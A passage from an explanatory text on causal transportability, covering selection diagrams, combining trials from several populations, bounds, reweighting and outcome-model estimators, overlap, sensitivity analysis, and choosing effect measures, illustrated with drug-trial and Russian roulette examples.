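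The marker formula doesn't use New York's outcomes either, which matters when the outcome takes years to appear. Researchers often use a quick measurement such as cholesterol as a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for a slower outcome such as heart disease. A surrogate that predicts well in one trial may stop doing so when conditions change. In *External Validity and Transportability*, Pearl and Bareinboim describe how this could happen within a single city. After a drug trial finds that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers rush to sell other products that lower cholesterol, and the drug's effect on cholesterol changes. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore define Z as a surrogate for Y if observing Z in the target, where conditions may differ, is enough to transport the effect on Y without measuring Y again.

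The same reasoning can save work when the aim is prediction and there is no experiment at all. Suppose that age influences diet, diet influences the risk of a disease, and a blood test responds to both the disease and the patient's age. Doctors in Los Angeles have studied all four variables. Doctors in New York want to know how likely a patient with a given test result is to have the disease. If the cities differ only in how diet depends on age, the joint distribution in New York is

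P*(age, diet, disease, test) = P(age) × P*(diet | age) × P(disease | diet) × P(test | disease, age)

Only P*(diet | age) needs new data. New York can therefore survey people's ages and diets and work out what a test result means there without testing or diagnosing anybody. In their 2011 paper, Pearl and Bareinboim give an abstract diagram with this structure and note that investigators can often choose which variables to measure. If diet is expensive to record, they can record age and disease instead and leave diet out of the model.

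## When transport is impossible, and what several sources or bounds add

We can prove that an effect isn't transportable by finding two pairs of models that fit the selection diagram and agree on all the available data but disagree on the effect in New York. Any formula based on those data would give the same number for both pairs, so it would be wrong for at least one. Bareinboim and Pearl point out that this is harder than proving an effect unidentifiable within one city, where the two models need to agree only on the observational data.

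### A coin that defeats every formula

The earlier example of a hidden coin U extends to two cities. Suppose the coin determines who is health-conscious, and only health-conscious people take the drug, so X copies U. In Los Angeles nobody recovers, with or without the drug. The mechanism for recovery may differ in New York, where either the drug cures people (Y copies X) or health-conscious people recover on their own (Y copies U).

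| | The drug cures New Yorkers | Health-conscious New Yorkers recover anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, observed | Nobody recovers | Nobody recovers |
| Los Angeles, trial | Nobody recovers | Nobody recovers |
| New York, observed | Exactly those who take the drug recover | Exactly those who take the drug recover |
| New York, if everybody took the drug | 100% recover | 50% recover |

The first three rows contain everything investigators could learn, and they are identical in both columns. The probability of recovery under treatment in New York could be 100% or 50%, so it isn't transportable. The same problem would arise if chance reversed a tenth of all outcomes in both cities. The first three rows would still match, and the last row would read 90% and 50%.

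The diagram has an arrow from X to Y, a dashed arc between them, and a selection node pointing at Y. Bareinboim and Pearl call it the s-bow arc and show that it is the smallest diagram in which transport fails. The Los Angeles trial would give the answer directly if there were no selection node, and New York's own records would give it if there were no dashed arc.

The obstacle can also lie upstream of the outcome. To apply the coin example to the marker diagram, let Y be cholesterol instead of recovery, and let heart disease depend only on cholesterol. The same two pairs of models then give different answers for heart disease, although no selection node points at it. This is why hidden confounding between treatment and marker ruled out a formula for that diagram.

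Bareinboim and Pearl call the general pattern an s-hedge, and they prove that an effect is transportable exactly when the diagram contains none. Roughly, an s-hedge is a cluster of variables that influences the outcome and has two further features. A selection node points into the cluster, so experimental results from the source city may not hold in the target city. Dashed arcs also connect the cluster to the treatment, so we can't use observations from the target city to separate the treatment's effect from confounding.

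### Combining several sources

A second source can help if it shares with New York the mechanism that Los Angeles doesn't. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, give an example with a drug X, a biomarker Z and survival Y. Suppose Z is cholesterol, Y is avoiding heart disease, and Chicago has also run a trial:

X → Z → Y, with dashed arcs between X and Z and between X and Y

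Los Angeles: S → Y

Chicago: S → Z

Cholesterol responds to the drug in Los Angeles as it does in New York, but the hospitals differ, so the same cholesterol level may lead to a different outcome. Chicago's hospitals are like New York's, but its residents' cholesterol responds differently. Neither trial alone is enough. Los Angeles can't supply the step from cholesterol to heart disease, Chicago can't supply the step from drug to cholesterol, and the confounding prevents New York's records from supplying either. Together, the two trials give

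P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_LA(z | do(x)) × P_Chicago(y | do(z))

The second factor describes an experiment that sets cholesterol itself. In this diagram it equals P_Chicago(y | do(x), z), so an ordinary drug trial that also records cholesterol is enough to estimate it.

Suppose the drug brings cholesterol below the threshold in 80% of Los Angeles patients and 30% of Chicago patients. In Los Angeles, 70% of those below the threshold avoid heart disease, and 40% of the others do. In Chicago the figures are 90% and 60%. Under treatment, the overall rate of avoiding heart disease is 64% in Los Angeles and 69% in Chicago. New York combines the better cholesterol response with the better hospitals, so its rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%. This is higher than the rate in either trial, so no weighted average of the two trials' overall results could have produced it.

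The formula also needs no data from New York. In a larger example, Bareinboim and Pearl derive a formula that uses experiments from both sources and observations from the target.

More sources don't always help. If Chicago differed from New York in the same mechanisms as Los Angeles does, adding its trial would not make the effect transportable. Even if the two cities differed from New York in separate mechanisms, their trials might not be enough if a hidden factor, such as a gene, affected both cholesterol and heart disease. We could not then treat the two steps separately, and we would need one city that shares both mechanisms with New York. Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm that decides such cases for any collection of sources and prove it complete.

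### When only some experiments are possible

So far we have assumed that investigators can run any experiment in the source, but often they can't. For instance, a trial can assign people a diet but can't directly assign them a cholesterol level.

Suppose we want the effect of cholesterol X on heart disease Y in New York, and Los Angeles has run a trial of diet, Z. Diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol. Hidden factors confound diet with cholesterol and diet with heart disease, but nothing else confounds cholesterol with heart disease. The cities differ only in how people choose their diets. Randomizing diet removes the confounding, so

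P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | x, do(z))

Investigators can therefore compare trial participants who reached different cholesterol levels on the same assigned diet. The right side of the equation should also have the same value for every assigned diet, so they can partially check the diagram by testing whether it does.

Bareinboim and Pearl call this problem z-transportability. Later work handles limited experiments and several sources together. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, use a definition from 2020 that gives each source a list of the sets of variables that somebody has randomized there. In one of their examples, the aim is to find the effect of A on Y in the target. The first source has only observational data, and the second has a trial that randomized A and C together. With B as the fourth variable, the formula is

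P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_b,c P₁(c | a, b) × P₂(b, y | do(a), do(c))

If the second source had randomized only B, we could no longer use the formula, even if the first source had also run a trial of C, but the data would still bound the effect.

### Bounding what cannot be computed

In the coin example, half of New Yorkers take the drug and recover. They would still recover if everybody had to take it. We don't know what the drug would do for the other half, so between none and all of them would recover. The probability of recovery under treatment is therefore between 0.5 and 1. In general,

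P*(x, y) ≤ P*(y | do(x)) ≤ P*(x, y) + 1 − P*(x)

The two possibilities in the table lie at the ends of this interval, so the data can't narrow it further. By the same reasoning, recovery without the drug is between 0 and 0.5. The drug's effect could then be anything from 0 to 1, so the drug isn't harmful but may have no effect.

Partial transportability extends this reasoning to larger diagrams and several sources. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, consider a quantity in the target, such as the error rate of a classifier (a program that assigns labels to cases), when there are no data from the target. They search over all sets of models, one for each source and one for the target, that meet two conditions. Each source's model must reproduce that source's observed data, and any two models must share every mechanism that the diagram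 represents as the same in both. The largest value of the target quantity among these models is its upper bound, and the smallest would be its lower bound. Assumptions about the form of the mechanisms could narrow the interval.

A method that Balke and Pearl published in the 1990s makes the search manageable when the variables have finitely many values. If X and Y each take two values, a person's Y can respond to X in only four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Combining these four responses with the two possible values of X gives eight types of people. A model only has to specify how common each type is, however complicated the hidden factors are. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the maximum over such models is a tight upper bound, meaning that some model consistent with the data and the diagram attains it.

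The number of types grows quickly with more variables, so for larger problems they represent each mechanism with a neural network, using the same network for any mechanism that two populations share. They prove that the bound remains tight as the data grow without limit, provided the search finds the true maximum.

In practice, the search for a classifier's worst-case error in the target may stop too early and give a figure that is too low, which is a serious flaw in a safety guarantee. One simulated classifier relied on a variable W whose mechanism could change in the target. The classifier was wrong 1% and 4% of the time in the two sources, and the search put its worst-case error in the target at 90%. But the stated assumptions allow W to be reversed in the target, which would make the classifier wrong every time.

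In their second experiment, a classifier had to sort images of handwritten digits into those below five and those of five or more. The researchers colored the digits so that color matched the correct label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, and assumed that this relation might change in the target. A classifier trained in the ordinary way had a worst-case error of about 95% because it relied on color. Two methods designed to make classifiers robust had worst-case errors of 90% and 65%, still worse than guessing.

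Jalaldoust and colleagues then alternated between finding the worst target for the current classifier and retraining it on data from all the worst targets found so far. After three rounds, the worst-case error had fallen to about 25%, the same as for a classifier trained on images without color. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct, since only their method had access to the selection diagram. They also built the images themselves, so they knew that only the coloring could change. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can use a correct diagram, but not whether anyone could draw one for real data.

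### Learning by trial in the target

Bounds are more useful when the investigator can also experiment in the target. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes a reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. Park and Lee study how data from other populations can reduce regret.

Copying the best action from the source can be a mistake. In a simplified version of their example, a drug helps people who lack an unrecorded trait, while people who have it do well only without the drug. If 40% of Houston's population has the trait, 60% of the population does well with the drug and 40% without it. If 70% of Boston's population has the trait, those figures are 30% and 70%.

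Park and Lee use the diagram and the source data to calculate an interval for each action's average reward in the target. If the upper end for one action is below the lower end for another, the learner never tries the first. For the remaining actions, they adapt a standard method that always chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. Their version keeps each estimate within the action's interval. They prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

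One simulation had four possible actions, and the interval for one of them ran from 0.8325 to 1. The intervals for two others ended just below 0.8, so the learner discarded those two actions before the first round. After 50,000 rounds, its regret was 37% of the regret of a learner with the same causal diagram but no source data. In two other simulations, the figures were 39% and 55%. In the 39% case, the intervals didn't eliminate any action but still improved the learner's choices.

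The regret guarantee holds only if the intervals are valid, a condition Park and Lee (2026) state in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*. If the analyst omits a necessary selection node, the learner may discard the best action at the start and then keep losing reward however long it runs. Park and Lee also correct some of the graphical statements, algorithms and proofs in their earlier papers and recompute experiments, so the simulation figures from 2025 are provisional.

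### Uncertainty about the diagram

Observational data usually can't single out one causal diagram. If two variables are correlated, for example, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or a hidden factor may cause both. Diagrams that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. A partial ancestral graph represents a class of equivalent diagrams. It shows the arrowheads and tails that every member shares and marks the undetermined ends of edges with circles.

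Park and Lee ask which interventions are still worth trying when the learner knows only this summary. Their algorithm takes a set of variables and tries different ways of resolving the circles around those variables and the outcome, discarding any that match no member of the class. They prove that the algorithm accepts a set exactly when, in at least one member of the class, the set has no redundant variables and intervening on it could be the best choice. The learner can therefore ignore every other set without losing the best action.

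This result concerns which actions to try within one population. It doesn't give a transport formula that holds for every diagram in the class, and the paper treats transport as a separate extension. A learner that transfers data from elsewhere also needs to know where the selection nodes belong, which a summary of one population's independences doesn't show.

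## Estimating a transported effect from data

Because a trial has a limited number of participants, researchers can only estimate the terms of a transport formula. The three main methods are reweighting the trial's participants, modeling their outcomes, and combining the two. The methods below apply to diagrams like the age diagram, where S points only at variables that precede treatment. They need data on the same variables from the trial and from a sample of the target population, but not outcomes from the target.

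### Reweighting participants

Reweighting makes a trial resemble the target by counting some participants more than others. If age is the only variable that matters, each participant of age z gets the weight

w(z) = P*(z) / P(z)

Each participant's weight is their age group's share of New York's population divided by its share of the trial. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 participants are under 50, but only 40% of New Yorkers are. Each younger participant gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, and each older one gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The analyst then takes the weighted average outcome in the treated group and subtracts the weighted average in the untreated group. If the effect is 10 points for younger people and 30 for older people, as before, the result is 22 points.

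With many variables, most groups are too small for this. Analysts instead pool the trial with a sample from the target and fit a model, often a logistic regression, that predicts the probability π that a person with given characteristics is in the trial. The weight is then (1 − π) / π, the odds of being in the target sample. With a sample of 1,000 New Yorkers, the pooled data for people under 50 contain 400 New Yorkers and 700 trial participants, so the odds for that group are 400 / 700, again about 0.57. Buchanan, Hudgens and colleagues (2018) note in *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials using Inverse Probability of Sampling Weights* that investigators know how they assigned the treatment but not how people came to take part, so they have to model participation.

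Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 700 in this example, compared with 1,000 actual participants. If only 50 participants had been aged 50 or over, each would count 12 times and the effective sample size would be about 136. Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights, but Degtiar and Rose note that this introduces bias because it changes the population the estimate describes.

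The target sample can be unrepresentative too. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) uses health records from All of Us, a large American research cohort, to extend the findings of a trial of depression care for heart patients. The paper distinguishes the cohort from the population it represents. If people who join All of Us differ from other patients, weights based on their records produce an estimate for the cohort, not the country.

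### The ACTG 320 trial

An early and much-cited application concerns ACTG 320, an HIV treatment trial that began in 1996. The trial randomly assigned 1,156 people in the United States to either two older drugs or the same kind of combination plus indinavir, a protease inhibitor. Over about a year, 63 people in the two-drug group and 33 in the three-drug group developed AIDS or died. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly these events occurred in the two groups, was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.77), so adding indinavir roughly halved the rate.

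Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, asked what the effect would have been among people infected with HIV in the United States in 2006. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had estimated the number of these people by age, sex and race. Cole and Stuart used these characteristics to model participation in the trial and reweighted its data accordingly. The hazard ratio rose to 0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.33 to 1.00, so the estimated benefit was slightly smaller and much less certain. In their simulations, where the effect varied between people, the unweighted estimate was biased and the weighted one was largely unbiased.

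The reweighted result is valid only if age, sex and race are the only relevant differences, which is doubtful. ACTG 320 admitted only people with fewer than 200 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimeter of blood and at least three months of earlier treatment with zidovudine. Newly infected people usually have many more CD4 cells and haven't taken any HIV drugs. If either difference changes the benefit of indinavir, weighting by age, sex and race won't correct for it.

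### Modeling outcomes, and combining the two

The second approach uses the trial to predict outcomes in the target sample. The analyst fits one model to the treated participants and another to the untreated ones, predicts each target person's outcome with both models, and averages the differences. If each model is just the recovery rate in each of the two age groups, the estimate is again 22 points.

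Outcome modeling and weighting give different answers when their models simplify reality. Degtiar and Rose write that outcome models often give more precise estimates, since they can use anything that predicts the outcome, and that they work well when few people enter the study. But outcome models must correctly describe how the effect varies between people. Weighting doesn't require this, and one set of weights works for every outcome the trial measured, but it does require a correct model of participation.

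Doubly robust estimators use both models and need only one of them to be correct. Let m(z) be the predicted outcome under treatment for a person of age z, let n be the size of the target sample, and let w be the odds weight divided by the probability of receiving the treatment. The estimated average outcome under treatment is

(1/n) × [ Σ m(z) over the target sample + Σ w × (y − m(z)) over treated participants ]

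The first sum is the outcome model's answer. The second corrects it by the model's errors in the trial, weighted to match the target.

Suppose 40% of people recover without treatment at any age, and treatment raises this to 50% in the young and 70% in the old. An outcome model that ignores age predicts 56% for every treated person, the average in the trial. This prediction is 6 points too high for the young and 14 too low for the old. In a city that is 40% young, the weighted average of the errors is 0.4 × (−6) + 0.6 × 14 = 6 points, and adding this to 56% gives the correct estimate of 62%. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero within each age group, so the weights make no difference. But if some unmeasured variable also modifies the effect and differs between the cities, the outcome model and the weights can both be wrong in the same way.

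*Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (Ung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops estimators of this kind for treatments that no trial has compared directly. The ACCEPT trial of psoriasis drugs compared etanercept with ustekinumab, and the PHOENIX 1 trial compared ustekinumab with a placebo. To compare etanercept with a placebo, an analyst could assume that similar patients would do equally well on the placebo in both trials. Or the analyst could assume only that the difference between placebo and ustekinumab is the same for similar patients in both trials, and use the ustekinumab groups to connect the trials. The second assumption is weaker, because it still holds if patients in one trial do better by the same amount on every treatment, but using it requires a treatment that both trials included.

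### Overlap

All of these methods require overlap: every kind of person in the target must also occur in the trial, at least with respect to the variables in the transport formula. Suppose half of the participants are under 50, half are 50 to 74, and nobody is older. The effects in the two groups are 10 and 30 points. In New York, the three age groups make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the population. The transport formula gives

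0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × (effect at 75 and over) = 16 + 0.2 × (effect at 75 and over)

The trial doesn't provide the last term, however many people under 75 it enrolls. If the effect keeps rising by 20 points per age group, it is 50 points in the oldest group and the average is 26. If it levels off at 30, the average is 22. If the oldest patients tolerate the drug badly and it lowers their recovery rate by 20 points, the average is 12. The trial data fit all three possibilities equally well, so choosing among them requires an assumption about how the effect depends on age. Without one, the average could be anywhere from −4 to 36 points.

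Statistical software may still return a single number. Weighting ignores the missing group and gives 20 points, which is the effect for New Yorkers under 75. An outcome model extends the analyst's chosen curve to the missing group, and Degtiar and Rose warn that the reported uncertainty often doesn't grow to reflect this extrapolation. AI developers have the same problem when every model in their experiments is smaller than the one they want to learn about.

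Summary measures of similarity can miss the problem. Degtiar and Rose describe an index by Elizabeth Tipton that groups people by their estimated probability of participation, multiplies each group's share of the trial by its share of the target, and adds up the square roots of these products. A score above 0.9 suggests that a study generalizes well, and a score below 0.5 suggests that generalizing would be very hard. Our example scores 0.89, although we can learn nothing from the trial about a fifth of New Yorkers.

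*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) recommends inspecting the weights and the effective sample size, and limiting extrapolation or redefining the target if overlap is poor. For example, an analyst could report the effect only for New Yorkers under 75 and state that they make up 80% of the population. Redefining the target is often the most honest option, but it doesn't help a doctor whose patient is 80. *Weight a Minute* (2025) also treats the choice of target as a central design decision, because the bias of its reweighted estimates grew as the target moved further from a well-represented population.

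### Choosing covariates

The simulations in *Variable selection for transportability* suggest that it is a mistake to adjust for every variable that differs between trial and target. The true effect was 70 in the trial and 40 in the target, and one variable accounted for the whole difference. The researchers generated 5,000 datasets under each of three sets of conditions and fitted outcome models that included various additional variables.

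Every model that included the necessary variable gave unbiased estimates, but their precision varied. Estimates were most precise when the model included all causes of the outcome, even those that didn't modify the effect or differ between the populations, and least precise when it added a variable that differed between the populations but had no influence on the outcome. Investigators should therefore start by asking what affects the outcome, although differences between the populations are easier to see.

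The simulated models also had the correct form, so they stayed unbiased even where the trial contained few people like those in the target. Analysts working with real data can't count on having the correct form, and they rarely know which variables are necessary. Degtiar and Rose think it is usually worse to leave out an effect modifier than to include an unnecessary variable.

The set of variables needed to transport an effect depends on the scale used to measure it, because effect modification does too. In a hypothetical example from *Variable selection for transportability*, adjusting for blood pressure is enough to transport the risk difference for a program's effect on cognitive decline, but transporting the risk ratio also requires adjusting for a gene variant that affects the risk.

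### Sensitivity to a missing effect modifier

Target data often cover only a few basic characteristics, so analysts need to know how much a missing variable could change the result. Ackerman, Nguyen and Stuart (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Effect Modification when Generalizing Findings from Randomized Trials*, distinguish effect modifiers measured in the trial but not in the target sample from those measured in neither.

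*Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* starts with the simplest case of the first kind, a linear model. The corrected effect is

estimate + (change in effect per unit of the modifier) × (target mean − reweighted trial mean)

Suppose the drug helps carriers of a gene variant 15 points more than noncarriers of the same age, and 20% of participants carry it after reweighting by age. Nobody knows how common the variant is in New York. If no New Yorker carries it, the estimate of 22 points falls to 22 − 15 × 0.2 = 19. If all of them do, it rises to 22 + 15 × 0.8 = 34. The drug is therefore beneficial on average in New York however common the variant is there, provided the model is right and we ignore sampling error.

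If nobody measured the modifier, the analyst has to vary both how much it changes the effect and how much its prevalence differs between the reweighted trial and the target population. The 22-point benefit would disappear if, for example, some trait reduced the effect by 44 points and were 50 percentage points more common in New York than in the reweighted trial. Experts can then judge whether such a trait is plausible.

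*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a method for bounding the effect in the target without describing a particular modifier. The analyst instead limits how much the distribution of outcomes may differ between trial and target among people with the same treatment and measured characteristics. Choosing that limit still takes outside knowledge, since the target sample contains no outcomes.

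### Testing an estimate

When some outcomes from the target are available, researchers can partly test the assumptions. If New Yorkers who don't take the drug receive the same care as the trial's untreated group, their recovery rate should match the reweighted rate in that group. Degtiar and Rose describe formal versions of this check that use equivalence tests, which an estimate passes only if the data show that the difference is small. An ordinary test for a difference is easy to pass with a small sample. Even a close match doesn't prove that the effect carries over, because a gene variant might change how people respond to the drug without affecting recovery in those who don't take it. A trial in the target is a more direct check, and researchers have compared reweighted results with actual results at the sites of several social programs.

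With several trials, analysts can transport each result to the same target and test whether the estimates agree. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) simulates this with three trials and an effect modifier omitted from the analysis. With 1,000 participants per trial, the test detected strong unobserved effect modification 88.4% of the time. However, if the modifier is equally common in all the trials and its frequency differs only in the target, the estimates will agree even though they are all wrong.

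Vassimon Manela, Yang and Evans (2025), in *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference*, test whether an estimation method generalizes. They simulate data for a source and a target with different covariate distributions, basing the simulations on real data but setting the true effect themselves. They fit the method to the simulated source, use it to predict the average outcome under treatment in the target, and repeat this many times. They then use a statistical test to compare the predictions with the known truth. A low p-value is evidence that the method doesn't generalize under that shift. This procedure can detect a model that extrapolates badly, but it can't detect whether the real populations differ in a mechanism that the simulation assumes they share.

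## What knowing the form of a mechanism adds

The transport formulas and impossibility proofs so far allow each function in a model to have any shape. Researchers sometimes know how the causes of an outcome combine, and this knowledge can justify transferring a finding when a diagram alone can't. The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt and several co-authors think that selection diagrams neglect such knowledge, while Carlos Cinelli and Judea Pearl argue that the diagrams can accommodate it. Both sides use Russian roulette as an example.

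### Russian roulette in two populations

In Russian roulette, a player loads one bullet into a revolver with six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at his own head. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles randomly assigns healthy volunteers to play once or not at all. Within a year, 1% of those who don't play die of other causes. The game kills one in six of those who would otherwise have lived, so the risk among players is 1% + 99% / 6 = 17.5%.

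The target is a group of seriously ill patients in New York. None of them plays, and 30% die within a year. If all of them had to play, 30% + 70% / 6, or about 41.7%, would die. The table compares four ways of measuring the effect of playing. The last column gives the risk an analyst would predict for New York by assuming the Los Angeles value holds there.

| Measure | Los Angeles | New York | Predicted New York risk |
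|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 16.5 points | 11.7 points | 46.5% |
| Risk ratio | 17.5 | 1.4 | 525% |
| Odds ratio | 21 | 1.7 | 90% |
| Survival ratio | 5/6 | 5/6 | 41.7% |

The survival ratio is the probability of surviving with the game divided by the probability of surviving without it. It stays the same because it equals the share of empty chambers.

The simplest selection diagram has an arrow from playing, X, to death, Y. Other causes of death differ between the populations, so the selection node S also points at Y. No variable can separate S from Y, and New York has no players to observe, so no transport formula exists. This conclusion is correct for the diagram because a selection node on death lets the whole mechanism differ, so the New York revolvers could have six bullets or none.

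### Huitfeldt's objection

In *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, Huitfeldt and three colleagues distinguish between assuming that people who share certain characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations, with treatment and without it, and assuming that a measure of the effect, such as a ratio, is the same. Selection diagrams deal with the first assumption, so the analyst has to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations, which for Russian roulette means every such cause of death. An analyst who transports the survival ratio has to account only for whatever changes the size of the effect, such as the number of chambers in the revolver.

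Their example is a trial in which homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If unmeasured causes of heart disease differ in the target, an analyst who relies on equal distributions probably can't make any prediction there, although most people would still expect homeopathy to do nothing. Selection diagrams can express this expectation only through the stronger claim that homeopathy affects nobody. An analyst who believes this can leave out the arrow from X to Y, and the effect is then zero wherever S points. The trial doesn't justify removing the arrow, because it shows only that the average effect in one population is close to zero.

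### Splitting the outcome into its causes

Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, agree that the simple diagram gives no answer. They respond by adding two variables. H is 1 if the person's health would kill them within the year, and B is 1 if the bullet lines up with the trigger. S points at H but not at B, and no arrow or dashed arc connects H and B. They also specify the equation for death:

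Y = H or (X and B)

This is a functional constraint, an assumption about the shape of an equation and not just its inputs. (The scaling laws that AI developers fit to small models are another.)

Let Y₀ be what would happen to a person who doesn't play, and Y₁ what would happen to the same person if they did. The equation implies

Y₀ = H

Y₁ = Y₀ or B

Once we know whether a person would die without playing, only B affects whether they would die if they played, and B has the same distribution in both populations. The probability that playing kills someone who would otherwise live is therefore also the same. This is a probability of sufficiency, written PS, and the Los Angeles trial gives its value:

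PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | Y₀ = 0) = (0.175 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 1/6

The risk in New York follows:

P*(Y₁ = 1) = P*(Y₀ = 1) + PS × P*(Y₀ = 0) = 0.30 + 0.70 / 6 ≈ 0.417

The survival ratio is 1 − PS, which explains why it didn't change in the table.

Adding H and B to the diagram would not have been enough without the equation, because the path S → H → Y is still open and nobody can observe H in a player who was shot, since that player might have died anyway. The equation solves this by making H equal to Y₀, so New York's death records show how common H is. It also implies that a player with H = 1 dies whether or not the gun fires.

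Other probabilities of causation can differ between the populations. One is the probability of necessity, the chance that a player who died would have lived without the game. It is 16.5 / 17.5, or 94%, in Los Angeles, but 28% in New York, where many of the dead players would have died anyway.

### If the treatment can also save people

The calculation assumes monotonicity, which here means that playing never prevents a death. This is obvious for Russian roulette but not for most drugs. Without monotonicity, Cinelli and Pearl can still bound the answer if both populations have the same probability that the treatment kills someone who would otherwise live and the same probability that it saves someone who would otherwise die.

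The bounds can be wide. Only 1% of the Los Angeles volunteers would die without the treatment, so the trial provides almost no information about whether the treatment saves such people. If it saves none of them, it kills 16.7% of the others. If it saves all of them, it must kill 17.7% of the others to produce the same 17.5% death rate. In New York, the death rate would be 41.7% in the first case and 0.7 × 17.7%, or 12.4%, in the second. The treatment could therefore raise the death rate there by almost 12 percentage points or lower it by almost 18.

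Cinelli and Pearl prove that, in cases like this one, the interval's width is the difference between the two baseline risks divided by one minus the source's baseline risk. Here the width is 0.29 / 0.99, or about 29 percentage points. In their version of the example, New York's baseline risk is 5%, and the interval runs only from 16.8% to 20.8%.

Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, had already warned about such reversals. In one of their examples, a treatment prevents 95% of the cases that would otherwise occur but causes the disease in 1% of everyone else. The treatment doubles the risk where the baseline risk is 0.5%, but cuts it by about three quarters where the baseline risk is 5%.

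A second trial can replace the assumption of monotonicity. Suppose Chicago also runs a trial, and 10% of those who don't play die, compared with 25% of those who do. The two trials give two equations for the two unknown probabilities, and the only solution is that playing saves nobody and kills one sixth of those who would otherwise live. The data can also contradict the model's assumption that these probabilities are the same in both cities. If Chicago's baseline risk had been 5% instead of 10%, the solution would include an impossible probability of −1.03.

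### If the causes are not independent

The calculation also requires that B and H be independent. Suppose 10% of people in both cities are prone to allergies, and a drug would trigger a reaction in half of them and in nobody else. Without the drug, pollen causes a reaction in 20% of allergy-prone people in Los Angeles and 80% in New York. Among people who wouldn't react without the drug, the drug triggers a reaction in 4 out of 98 in Los Angeles and 1 out of 92 in New York, because pollen has already affected most of the New Yorkers who are vulnerable to the drug. An analyst who transported the Los Angeles figure would predict that 11.8% of treated New Yorkers react, but the true figure is 9%.

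In the diagram, allergy-proneness is a hidden common cause of H and B, and conditioning on Y₀ opens a path from S to Y₁ through it. Measuring allergy-proneness solves this problem. In both cities, the drug triggers a reaction in half of the allergy-prone people who would not otherwise react.

Cinelli and Pearl raise this problem about an example by Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson, in which an antibiotic saves only patients whose bacteria carry a certain gene. Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest that the effect may carry over between two populations because the gene is equally common in both. Cinelli and Pearl draw two diagrams that fit this description. In one of them, a hidden factor confounds the gene with other causes of death, so the conclusion fails. This is a fair criticism of the verbal example, but Huitfeldt and colleagues state in an appendix that the gene must be independent of baseline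 risk.

### Choosing an effect measure

Doctors often estimate a patient's risk under treatment by multiplying the risk without treatment by a published risk ratio. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson show how much the prediction can depend on which ratio is assumed to stay constant. In their example, 2% of untreated people and 3% of treated people in a trial have a side effect, while the risk without treatment in the target population is 10%. A constant risk ratio predicts a 15% risk under treatment, while a constant survival ratio (the ratio of the probabilities of avoiding the side effect) predicts 10.9%. For the 15% prediction to be correct, the drug would have to harm 5.6% of those who would otherwise be unaffected, compared with 1% in the trial.

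Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, recommend the survival ratio for treatments that increase a risk and the ordinary risk ratio for treatments that reduce it. They take both the title and the recommendation from a 1958 article by Mindel Sheps. They choose between the ratios by considering which hidden "switches" are biologically plausible. Some people may carry a gene that makes penicillin trigger anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. If that gene is equally common in every population and unrelated to other causes of anaphylaxis, the survival ratio is constant across populations. For the risk ratio to be constant, some people would need a gene that protects them from every kind of anaphylaxis as long as they avoid penicillin, which is hard to believe.

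For treatments that reduce a risk, the argument is reversed. Penicillin may prevent rheumatic fever in patients whose bacteria are susceptible to it, and if susceptible bacteria are equally common in two populations, the risk ratio is the same in both. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives data on blood pressure drugs that fit this pattern. The drugs multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and in those with a baseline risk of 20%, although the risk difference was 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second.

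The choice between the risk ratio and the survival ratio can change medical advice. An Israeli study reported that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. If that ratio held for a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, the risk after vaccination would be 3.2%. Using the survival ratio from the same study, Huitfeldt and colleagues get 1.0027%. They acknowledge that this is too low if people with a high baseline risk are also more vulnerable to the vaccine.

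The right measure of a treatment's effect depends on the mechanism. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) points out that most generalization methods estimate the risk difference because it is mathematically convenient. Colnet and colleagues give a better reason for using it. If the treatment adds an amount that doesn't depend on the baseline, the analyst needs to adjust only for variables that change that amount. But a probability can't exceed 1, so this model works for yes-or-no outcomes only at some baseline risks. Colnet and colleagues also find that, in a model based on Russian roulette, the survival ratio is constant and the risk difference isn't.

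### How well the predictions have held up

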